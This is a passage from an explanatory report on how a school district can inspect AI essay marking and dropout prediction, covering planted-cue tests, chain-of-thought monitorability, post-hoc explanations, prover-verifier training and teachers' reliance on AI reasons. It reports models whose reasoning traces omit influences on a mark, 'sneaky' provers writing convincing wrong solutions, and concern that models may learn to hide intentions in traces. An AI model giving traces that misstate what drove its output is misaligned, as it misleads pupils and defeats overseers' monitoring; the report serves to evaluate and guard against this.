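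A model that breaks a mark into parts may not have assessed each part separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied the internal activity of 25 small models as they scored English exam answers by Taiwanese students. They took good answers, had another model spoil one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, and recorded how the scoring model's activity changed. From these changes they derived an adjustment to the model's activity for each quality. If the model assessed grammar separately, the grammar adjustment should help an answer with spoiled grammar more than the vocabulary adjustment does. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and the adjustments mostly changed one general impression of quality.

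The four trait marks that make up our pupil's 11 may likewise be a single impression divided into parts. The finding may not apply to commercial markers, which use larger and more heavily trained models, and human examiners also let one strong quality affect how they judge the others. Still, the district shouldn't assume that four marks reflect four separate judgements.

A model can also give reasons that sound like an examiner's without having used them to decide the mark. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared models' reasons with human raters' to find out why scores differ. Such a comparison can show whether a model gives appropriate reasons, but finding out whether those reasons produced the mark requires changing the input and seeing what happens.

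### A planted-cue test for the district

The district can run this test before it signs a contract. It takes 400 old essays, removes the names and has the company's system mark them. Then the system marks them again with one line added to the upload form, saying that the pupil attends a selective private school. The mark scheme gives no reason to consider the pupil's school. All the figures are illustrative.

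Suppose 80 of the 400 marks change, and the trace mentions the school in only 20 of those 80 cases. The obvious reading is that the school type changed all 80 marks and 60 pupils got a misleading explanation.

But some marks would have changed anyway. To find out how many, the district has the system mark the essays a third time, without the added line, and compares the results with the first run. If 60 marks change this time, the school type explains only about 20 of the original 80. The 20 traces that mention the school might belong to exactly those 20 essays or only to essays whose marks changed by chance, so the traces could have revealed every real effect or none.

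The table shows how the interpretation depends on the result of the third run, assuming that the marks that change by chance would have changed with or without the cue.

| Marks that change without the cue | Changes left for the cue to explain | Share of those that the traces disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 17–28% |
| 40 | 40 | 0–50% |
| 60 | 20 | 0–100% |
| 80 | 0 | No sign that the cue had any effect |

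In the first row, at most 8 of the 20 mentions could belong to marks that moved by chance. That leaves between 12 and 20 mentions out of 72, or 17% to 28%. The last row is quite realistic. A system that changes one mark in five on a second run, like the one in the earlier example of instructions for use, would produce 80 changes out of 400 with no cue. A buyer who skipped the third run would attribute those changes to the cue without evidence.

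The district can learn more from the same data by checking whether marks rose or fell, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with admissions. Chance should move about as many marks up as down, whereas a bias towards private schools would mostly push them up. With 80 changed marks, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 50 up and 30 down only about once in 30 tests. The size of the changes also matters, because a cue that adds one mark to each of 20 essays is less worrying than one that adds four.

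If the result is still unclear, the system could mark each essay five times with the cue and five times without, and the district could compare the averages. This would take 4,000 markings instead of 1,200. The district should also test a harmless line of similar length, such as the date of the upload, in case any extra text changes the marks.

Someone then has to read the traces, because a keyword search isn't enough. A trace might contain the sentence "The pupil attends a private school, but this is not relevant to the mark." If the mark rose anyway, the trace is misleading even though it mentions the school. The reader should count such cases separately from traces that give the school as a reason, and also check the traces of essays whose marks didn't change. If a quarter of those mention the school too, the model is probably just repeating the form, and a mention is very weak evidence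 that the school affected the mark.

This test's most useful result is whether the school type changes marks, which the district can learn without the traces. If it does, the district should remove the school type from the upload form, whether or not the traces disclose its influence. The traces become more important for influences that nobody has thought to test. Arcuschin and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having another model suggest influences to test, though no such list will be complete. They found, for instance, that two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

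### Why a readable trace can score full marks

A supplier may prefer a simpler measure that doesn't need hundreds of repeat markings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one. An AI system reads a trace and gives it two scores from 0 to 4, one for legibility and one for "coverage", which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer.

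The researchers tried it on five models, using very difficult exam questions and puzzles. Converted to percentages, the average scores were at least 97% for legibility and at least 95% for coverage. When the researchers scrambled the traces or deleted important steps, the scores fell, as they should.

A school can learn little about its essay marker from these figures, however impressive they look. The measure excludes faithfulness by design, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace. If a predicted mark had lowered our pupil's mark, a trace that gave clear reasons for 11 without mentioning the prediction could still get 4 out of 4 on both scores.

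Emmons and colleagues also score only correct answers, so that a confused trace on a question the model got wrong doesn't distort the result. That suits their purpose, but in a school, the pupils who ask to see the reasoning will mostly be those who think their marks are wrong, and many essays have no single correct mark.

They also leave out easy tasks. They argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard enough problem, but that on an easier task the trace may be a justification for an answer the model could have reached without it. Marking a school essay out of 20 may well be an easier task. The district's three-dots test would check whether the model could reach its mark without the trace.

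More tasks are becoming easy in this sense, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to oversee these models are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' improved ability to reason without a trace to improvements in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. A rule that relies on traces could therefore lose much of its value within a few years, even if every supplier obeyed it.

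Training can also make a trace less informative if developers reward it for looking acceptable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied models that had deteriorated in this way, among others, and found that a different kind of training could restore much of what was lost. So the quality of traces partly depends on what developers train for. Large buyers could influence that choice, but if they reward traces for looking careful and professional, they may only improve how the traces look.

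Rewarding suppliers for passing cue tests has a milder version of the same problem. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers might train models to mention hints without making the rest of the trace more faithful. A district should at least choose its own cues and not tell suppliers in advance what they are.

### Explanations added afterwards

A school that wants reasons for a pupil's dropout score will usually get a post-hoc explanation, such as a list that names absences and a change of school as the main causes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what the school has learned about the predictor from such a list. Their argument goes roughly like this:

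1. The school starts with every predictor that the company might have built, given what it already knows. If it knows only that the predictor uses decision trees, that is an enormous collection.
2. The score rules out every predictor that would have given this pupil a different score.
3. The explanation rules out every predictor that would have given her a different list of causes.
4. If the predictors that remain are simpler as a group than those left after step 2, the explanation was informative. If they could still treat other pupils in just as many complicated ways, it wasn't.

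To measure complexity in step 4, the researchers use Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a collection of functions can fit random noise. A collection that can fit almost any noise includes functions that behave in almost any way, so the school learns very little from knowing that it contains the real predictor.

They proved that SHAP, a widely used method, is not informative in this sense if the predictor could be any decision tree. Two predictors could give this pupil the same score and the same list, yet give very different scores to a pupil with one more absence. Some other popular methods fail in the same way for other broad classes of model. The results are about data in tables, such as attendance and grades, so they apply more to dropout scores than to essay marks.

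An explanation becomes informative if the school knows more about the predictor. For example, SHAP works for decision trees that are short enough, but a school with a short tree could just read it. For a more complicated predictor, the company could guarantee that similar pupils get similar scores, or that an explanation holds for a whole group of similar pupils. The school can test a claim like "Absences were the main factor for every pupil with this record and between 8 and 12 absences" much more easily than "Absences were the main factor for you."

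Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that today's methods would satisfy Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation. They expect an explanation to reveal something about the predictor in general, which may be more than a pupil needs. To challenge a decision, she may only need one true fact about her own case. If the school reruns her record with three absences removed and the score drops from high to medium, she has learned something useful, even though she still doesn't know how the predictor treats anyone else. An auditor would need to know how the predictor works more generally.

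A more basic reason for caution with these lists is that different methods often give very different explanations of the same output. A school that buys a dropout predictor should ask for explanations of its predictions for the same 50 pupils from two methods. If one method attributes a pupil's prediction to absences and the other to a change of school, a teacher shouldn't give a parent either as the reason.

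### What traces can still catch

A trace is weak evidence that a mark is sound, but it can still be strong evidence that something went wrong. A reader can spot a factual mistake, like the one about our pupil's quotation, without knowing whether the trace shows the reasoning the model used.

A trace might also show that the model misread the mark scheme, for example by marking out of 25 and scaling the result down, taking off marks for spelling when the scheme gives none for it, or applying the criteria for a different question. These mistakes are likely to affect many essays. A teacher who finds one in a single trace can search the other 9,999 traces for the same wording, which would be much quicker than re-marking all the essays.

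The mistake may not have changed the mark, since a model can write something false that doesn't affect its result. The district could correct the error in the instructions and run the essay again several times, or have a teacher mark it. For a single complaint, the teacher is the better choice because the pupil wants to know what her essay deserves.

Traces can also expose an improper influence. If one contains the sentence "A pupil at a selective school should do better than this", the district has good reason to act, even if 399 other traces never mention the school. Repeated runs improve the chances of finding such a sentence. When a small model in Zaman and Srivastava's study had followed a professor's suggestion, a single trace often failed to mention the professor, but the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor was close to 90%. Repeated runs helped much less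 with two other models, and hardly at all when the hint was hidden in the formatting or in background data about the question. The district can therefore investigate such a sentence when it finds one, but finding none doesn't prove that school type had no effect.

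## Estimating the cost in accuracy, choice of supplier and money

A reasoning trace that exposes a misread mark scheme is useful, but the district should know what it would give up to get one. The main drawback depends on the level of inspectability. Product documentation doesn't change the system, so it requires only the time to write it and run the tests it reports. Replacing a complicated predictor with an interpretable model may reduce accuracy. Requiring full reasoning traces mainly reduces the choice of suppliers, because some of the largest developers don't release them.

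### Whether simple models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the common belief that a model has to be complicated to be accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something people understand, such as age, absences or grades. She argues that when such data is well prepared, a neural network or random forest is often no more accurate than a short list of rules.

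Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Needing less information also leaves less room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

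Rudin thinks interpretability can even improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from people who could read a model, notice something odd and correct the data. Similarly, if a readable dropout model rated one school's pupils as unusually low-risk because none had any absences, someone might realise that the school had never uploaded its registers.

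The main burden is finding a good simple model. The software that found the three rules minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A school could set the penalty to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. But the search is computationally hard, and many organisations have no analyst who could run it. Companies also have little reason to offer such a model, since few customers would keep paying for three rules they could copy.

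Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes decision that needed a black-box model. Her experience is in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, so evidence from schools is still needed.

### Estimating what a pupil knows

The best evidence in education comes from knowledge tracing, in which tutoring software uses a pupil's past answers to estimate what the pupil knows. Researchers have spent a decade comparing interpretable and opaque methods on the same data.

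Bayesian knowledge tracing, the older method, assumes that a pupil either has or hasn't mastered a skill. It needs four numbers for each skill: the chances that a pupil knew it at the start, learns it during an exercise, guesses correctly without knowing it, and slips despite knowing it. Suppose the software thinks there is a 40% chance that a pupil can add fractions. Pupils who can add fractions slip 10% of the time, and pupils who can't guess correctly 20% of the time. (All these figures are illustrative.)

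1. The pupil answers correctly. The chance that she knew the skill and didn't slip is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that she didn't know it and guessed is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
2. The chance that she knows the skill is therefore 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%.
3. She may also have learned it from the exercise. If the chance of that is 15%, the estimate rises to 75% + 15% × 25%, or about 79%.

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 22%. A teacher can check these steps with a calculator and object to any of the four numbers.

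Deep knowledge tracing feeds the pupil's whole sequence of answers into a neural network, which outputs the pupil's probability of success on each exercise. For 50 skills, the network has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 200 in the Bayesian model. Hardly any of the network's numbers has a meaning by itself.

When Piech and colleagues introduced the deep method in 2015, it looked much more accurate than the Bayesian model. On data from ASSISTments, an online maths tutor, they reported an AUC of 0.86 for the deep method and 0.67 for the Bayesian model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

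Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, reran the Bayesian model and got a score of 0.73. They suspect that the original comparison calculated the two scores differently, which would account for nearly a third of the gap. They then looked for patterns that the network could use but the Bayesian model ignored, such as a distracted pupil getting several answers wrong in a row, or some pupils doing better at everything. When they let the Bayesian model account for pupils forgetting skills as well as learning them, its score rose to 0.83. After they extended it further to account for pupils' ability and related skills, it performed about as well as the network across four datasets.

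| Data | Extended Bayesian model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (ASSISTments) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| University engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Simulated pupils | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The extensions took expertise, as Rudin would expect, because Khajah and colleagues had to find and fix each weakness separately. The network's designers didn't need to analyse how pupils learn. A school that demanded an interpretable model would have lost 13 points of AUC on the maths data with the basic Bayesian version, but only three with the extended one.

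Later comparisons also include logistic regression, which adds up weighted counts of a pupil's right and wrong answers and converts the total into a probability. Gervet and colleagues found in 2020 that logistic models did best on small datasets and deep models did best on large ones. But *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (2023) reports that simple logistic regression was among the best models on two large datasets, and that a neural network did best on a small one. The amount of data therefore doesn't reliably predict which type will do better.

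According to *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), a 2021 analysis suggested that part of the deep models' lead comes from their first predictions about a pupil, before the software has seen many answers. That early advantage may matter little in a tutor that asks dozens of questions, because most of its predictions come later.

A model can predict pupils' answers well and still make poor teaching decisions. In Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen's *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (2025), models predicted the answers of simulated pupils and then chose their exercises. The two interpretable models, one Bayesian and one logistic, were 70.4% and 81.0% accurate, and the deep model was 71.9% accurate. The interpretable models stopped teaching only once the pupil had mastered both skills. The deep model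 stopped too early in 24% of simulations, and in most it never stopped, so the researchers had to end the session after 30 exercises. It gives no direct estimate of ability, so they had to infer from its predicted success rates when teaching should stop.

The simulation had only four exercises and two skills. It also calculated success from ability using the same type of curve as the logistic model, which may have helped that model. Even so, a buyer should ask how well the software decides when a pupil can move on, as well as how accurately it predicts the next answer.

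### If the alternative is a language model

If a company offers a school a general-purpose language model for the same job, choosing a specialised model instead is likely to improve accuracy. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found that three small knowledge-tracing models predicted 72% to 73% of pupils' answers correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o mini and 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A rule that used only how often other pupils got each question right also scored 66.5%.

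Three of the four researchers work for Eedi, an education company with an interest in the result, and the most accurate model was their own. The language models were small and are now old, and they could answer only "Yes" or "No". However, *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found much the same with four larger models that anyone can download. They scored 52% to 56%, while predicting "correct" every time would have scored 51.3%. One model was tested in two versions, and the one that writes out its reasoning scored less than two points higher than the one that doesn't. *FoundationalASSIST* did not tune the models or their instructions for the task.

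One explanation, from *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), is that language models respond to the current conversation but do not build a lasting record of how a pupil's knowledge changes. The small models that beat them in Eedi's comparison were also neural networks, so that result supports specialised models in general but provides little evidence about interpretable ones.

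A school can also keep an opaque model and explain its predictions afterwards, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. *KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a method that searches for which of a pupil's past wrong answers would have had to be right for the prediction to change. If the model expects her to fail at dividing decimals, the method might point her to earlier skills to practise first. It changed the prediction in up to 93% of tests. But on average it altered about 50 past answers, a quarter of the pupil's record, so the explanation may be long.

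### What a gap would mean for dropout scores and essay marks

A few points of accuracy are easier to judge as a number of pupils. Suppose a state has 10,000 pupils, of whom 1,000 will drop out, and two models each flag 2,000 pupils for extra help. The opaque model has a recall of 74%, meaning that it flags 74% of the future dropouts. The interpretable model has a recall of 70%, so it misses 40 more future dropouts.

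How much those 40 pupils lose depends on how well the help works. If it keeps in school one in ten of the flagged pupils who would otherwise drop out, about four more pupils leave because the state chose the interpretable model. If the help has no effect, which Perdomo and colleagues could not rule out in Wisconsin, the 40 lose nothing. However, staff who can see how a score was calculated may correct enough bad records to find some of the 40.

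Recall and overall accuracy are easy to confuse. A four-point drop in accuracy would mean 400 more wrong predictions per 10,000 pupils, including some false alarms, unlike a four-point drop in recall. A buyer comparing two products should ask for each one's recall when both flag the same number of pupils.

The four-point gap is hypothetical. The real gap could well be smaller, because dropout prediction uses the kind of data that Rudin has in mind, such as attendance and grades. The Wisconsin researchers argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by school and district, which also suggests that a simple rule may be good enough. But the result could differ for a system like Connecticut's, which uses random forests. A state can find out only by fitting a simple model to its own records and comparing it with the system it uses now.

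Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. A stricter version of her rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The reporting rule suits a school buyer better, because it shows the buyer the trade-off and leaves the decision to them.

Essays are different because no column in a table records the quality of an argument. In *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (2016), Taghipour and Ng compared a neural network with an older marking system that used features its designers had chosen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human marks and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the network scored 0.761 and the older system 0.705. Even the older system used far more features than a teacher could follow, so a short points table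 would probably do worse.

Pupils can also game a points table, a drawback that agreement with human markers doesn't measure. Our pupil got 11 from the table invented earlier, with 6 points for length and 4 for quotations. If she added 160 words of padding and any two quotations from the play, she would get 15. Rudin's answer is that a well-designed measure rewards only real improvement. That may be possible for dropout scores, because a pupil who improves her score by attending more often has probably reduced her risk of dropping out. It is much harder for essays, and the district would be unwise to replace the language model with a points table just to make the marking easier to inspect.

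### Training a language model to be readable

A rule that required only the reasoning trace a model already writes would not make the model's marking less accurate. Accuracy could fall if the rule also required the trace to be easy to follow, because developers might then have to train the model differently.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to measure this cost at OpenAI using primary-school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for getting the right answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, tackled each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of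 language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers then added a second, much smaller model, called the verifier. The training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The larger model, called the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
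3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

A solution simple enough for a weak model to check should also be simple enough for a person to check, and this was roughly true. By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's. But training with the verifier raised the prover's accuracy only half as much as training on right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final scores as 60% with the verifier and 80% without it.

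Twenty points would be a lot of accuracy to give up for a readable comment on an essay. However, the figure comes from one set of maths problems with known answers, so it may not apply to essays, where two good teachers can disagree about whether one deserves 11 or 13. Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that they overstated the loss, because they made the model use the same text to solve the problem and to explain it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to rewrite the solution for people.

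Kim and Lee tested that suggestion on small models, and the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The solver got 57.0% of problems right by itself and 56.9% after a "translator" rewrote its solutions. Their own version of the earlier method scored 22.3%, though they admit the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain the low score. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

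The translator avoids the loss, but its output doesn't show the original reasoning, which a full-trace rule is meant to provide. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the original, and 99.8% of theirs did. By that standard, a faithful translation could explain our pupil's mark of 11 with a clear paragraph about missing evidence, even if the model had based it on her predicted mark. The district would still need the original trace to check the explanation.

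### Which developers release the trace

In September, Ansari (2026) compared what four large providers release to customers such as the marking company. The comparison is part of *Beyond Training*, a review of ways to regulate AI systems in use.

| Provider | What a customer's software receives |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The full trace, a summary or only a signature, depending on the setting |
| OpenAI | A summary |
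| Google | A signature; the full trace appears only in Google's own console |
| Amazon | Whatever the developer of the model returns |

A signature here is a code that lets the provider's system confirm that its model produced a piece of reasoning and that nobody has changed it. It contains nothing a teacher could read, and outsiders cannot use it to check where the reasoning came from.

The district should check these entries for the exact model on offer, because the terms change. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its Claude 4 models, customers would normally get a summary and would need a special arrangement to get the full trace. Google's documentation that year said that customers' software could get summaries. If Anthropic's 2025 terms apply to the model that the marking company uses, none of the three developers' standard services would meet a full-trace rule.

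Developers give several reasons for withholding traces. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning. Publishing traces could weaken a developer's competitive advantage because a rival could train its own model on them.

Developers also have a reason to hide the trace from customers, which is to keep it useful for monitoring. If customers see the trace, the developer has to make sure that it contains nothing offensive or embarrassing, which may mean training the model to write presentable reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Schools have some interest in avoiding this too, because a trace is more likely to reveal an improper influence on a mark if the model hasn't been trained to make it presentable.

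These arguments are weaker against showing traces to a few people than against showing them to every customer. A developer could give the traces for a few hundred essays to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, without publishing them or making them suitable for pupils. The district could then check whether the model had misread the mark scheme, but a pupil who complained would still get only a summary.

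A strict full-trace rule would exclude OpenAI's standard service, Google's if Ansari's account is right, and every marking product built on them. The marking company couldn't comply by asking the model for an explanation in its answer, because that would produce stated reasons rather than the full trace. It would have to negotiate for access or switch models. If it switched, its old accuracy figures would no longer apply and the district would have to repeat its own tests. A rule that accepted summaries would exclude far fewer products, but the district couldn't tell what the summaries left out.

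Open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download and run, give the district another option. Many of them write a full trace that the person running the model can read directly. The district could also keep the exact version that marked an essay and run it again months later if the pupil appealed.

The marking company could run an open-weight model for the district, but someone would still have to maintain and secure the server. The model may mark less accurately than the one it replaces, or just as accurately. The district can only guess how much accuracy it would lose under a full-trace rule until it has both models mark the same 400 old essays and compares the results with teachers' marks.

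### The bill for 10,000 essays

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The cost of the traces is the number of essays times the tokens in each trace times the price per token. The table uses invented prices for a small model and a large one, which the district should replace with the price in its quote.

| Length of each trace | Tokens for 10,000 essays | Cost at $2 per million | Cost at $20 per million |
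|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10 million | $20 | $200 |
| 3,000 tokens | 30 million | $60 | $600 |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 million | $200 | $2,000 |

A trace of 3,000 tokens is about 2,250 words, more than three times as long as our pupil's essay. It would cost 6 cents even with the expensive model.

The district may already be paying the amounts in the table, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both charged for a model's full reasoning even when the customer sees only a summary. The amounts are extra only if the marking system would otherwise give a mark without reasoning first.

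Storage costs even less. At about six characters a word, 10,000 traces of 2,250 words take up 135 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Staff time is the larger expense, because someone has to negotiate the contract, control who can see the traces and delete them on schedule. The next table is based on traces of 3,000 tokens, the higher price and staff who cost $50 an hour.

| Item | Illustrative cost | Basis |
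|---|---|---|
| Producing the traces | $600 | Calculated from an assumed length and price |
| Storing them for a year | Under $1 | Calculated from an assumed length and storage price |
| Planted-cue test with 4,000 markings | $240 | Calculated from an assumed length and price |
| Setting up access, storage and deletion | $2,000 | A guess of 40 hours |
| Reading every trace | $25,000 | A guess of three minutes each |

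The total cost depends almost entirely on whether anyone reads the traces. If the district reads only the traces for pupils who complain, it pays about $3,000, mostly for set-up work that it wouldn't have to repeat for the next 10,000 essays.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of using models to predict answers, rather than mark essays, for 100,000 pupils with 40 predictions each. Each of the small specialised models would cost under $2. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, would cost $2,322, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, would cost $24,741 on a rented server.

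The open-weight figure depends on the hardware used. The server cost only 27 cents an hour, but it had no graphics processors, the chips that language models normally run on, and it took 55 minutes per pupil. A faster machine would cost more per hour but might be much cheaper overall. A district that wants an open-weight model for its reasoning traces should time it on 100 essays before comparing its price with a commercial service's.

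By contrast, an interpretable dropout model costs more to build but almost nothing to run. If an analyst costing $50 an hour spent 400 hours preparing the data and finding good rules, the model would cost $20,000, or $2 a pupil for 10,000 pupils in its first year. The 400 hours is a guess, and a state that shared the model with all its districts would spread the cost over many more pupils.

None of these sums includes any markup a supplier might add. The district should ask each company for two quotes, one with traces and one without. If the quote with traces is $5,000 higher and the traces cost $600 to produce, the district has room to negotiate.

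## Testing whether teachers, pupils and appeal panels can use the reasoning

Reasoning traces for all 10,000 of the district's essays would cost a few hundred dollars, but they are worth having only if they help the people who read them make better decisions. The experiments so far give little reason to expect that traces will help teachers check marks, because people who see a model's reasons tend to agree with it more often, even when it is wrong. Pupils and appeal panels have more to gain if they get something more useful than the trace itself.

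### Why reasons can make people worse at catching errors

Seeing exactly how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw its full formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat. The two-fact formula helped people predict the model's estimates for other flats, so they understood it. However, people who saw either formula were worse at correcting the model's biggest mistakes than those who saw only the estimate. One such mistake was greatly overpricing a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the flat was.

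In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

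The experiment most like checking a teacher's work is *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judged whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. Each participant judged 20 examples under each of five conditions, and the AI system's verdict was wrong in four of every 20. These are the tutors' results for three of the conditions.

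| What the tutor saw | Correct overall | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 70% | 52% | 25% | 6.7 |
| AI verdict | 70% | 66% | 21% | 5.9 |
| AI verdict with written reasons | 73% | 75% | 16% | 10.3 |

If the same rates held for 1,000 verdicts, 200 would be wrong. Tutors who saw only the verdicts would accept 132 of the wrong ones and reject 165 of the 800 correct ones, making 297 mistakes in total. Tutors who also read the reasons would accept 150 wrong verdicts and reject 125 correct ones, making 275 mistakes. Tutors who read the reasons would therefore make slightly fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the AI system's mistakes, which is a poor result for a school that asks for reasons so that teachers can catch the system's mistakes.

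Across both groups, written reasons significantly increased acceptance of wrong verdicts and reduced rejection of right ones, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's message had neither effect, although it took as long to read as the written reasons. The online panel followed the AI system more readily than the tutors did and was slightly more accurate as a result. Nobody's average accuracy reached the 80% that the system scored by itself.

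The results may differ for essays. Participants in this experiment spent seconds on each short message, and a teacher who takes several minutes over an essay has more chance to notice that a reason is wrong.

### What a teacher needs to spot a wrong mark

A teacher can have all the information needed to correct a mark and still leave much of the error in place. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise wrongly marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half that an AI system had.

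When the 5 was too harsh and was presented as a colleague's mark, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 away from the fair mark. Presenting it as an AI's mark increased that distance by about 0.3, after the researchers allowed for differences between the teachers. The AI label made no clear difference when the 5 was too generous. So if our pupil's 11 is too low, a teacher may be a little less likely to correct it when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague.

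The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under either label. The original mark was off by three marks, and teachers corrected about half of that after looking at a list that revealed the answer. Goulas and colleagues did not vary the reasons given for the mark, so we can't tell from their result whether an explanation would have helped. The result does suggest that putting more information on the screen won't be enough.

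The same researchers have planned a more direct test. Their registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), was to give 500 teachers no AI mark, 500 an AI mark, and 500 an AI mark with some context from the mark scheme and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI marks would be wrong. The results do not seem to be out yet. Because the third group gets both the context and the reason, the trial will not show which of the two made any difference.

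*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) provides some evidence on how detailed the reasons should be. Fourteen primary teachers reviewed AI marks for short maths answers. For half the questions, they could see the marking rule, the points for each step and the reason for each point. For the other half, they got a short summary. Each AI mark also had a high or low confidence label. The teachers could mark an answer themselves or look at the AI mark and then keep or change it. The table covers the cases where they looked at the AI mark.

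| Reasons shown | Confidence label | Wrong marks that teachers changed | Right marks that teachers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 95% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 86% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 87% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% |

When the teachers had the full steps, they changed fewer of the wrong marks but also made fewer of the right ones wrong, the same trade-off that Chen and colleagues found. One teacher said the system was using the correct marking rules, "so it seems like its mark should be correct". This is risky because the system writes its own list of points for each question, and badly written lists caused 37% of its errors. In those cases, the steps could look orderly and still follow the wrong rules.

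Fourteen teachers are too few to establish a difference of seven percentage points. Every teacher saw reasons of some kind, so the study didn't test whether reasons are better than none. The company that funded it also employed the teachers. The study is better evidence of how teachers behave than of exact rates. For example, the teachers said they trusted the summaries slightly more, but they accepted more marks when they had the full steps. A district therefore can't find out which format its teachers rely on by asking which one they trust.

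Reasons may still improve the comments that teachers write. Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices* summarises a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that educators gave better feedback when they saw an AI system's written reasons, but did not mark significantly more accurately. Better feedback could justify buying the feature for practice essays, but the feature isn't a safeguard against wrong marks.

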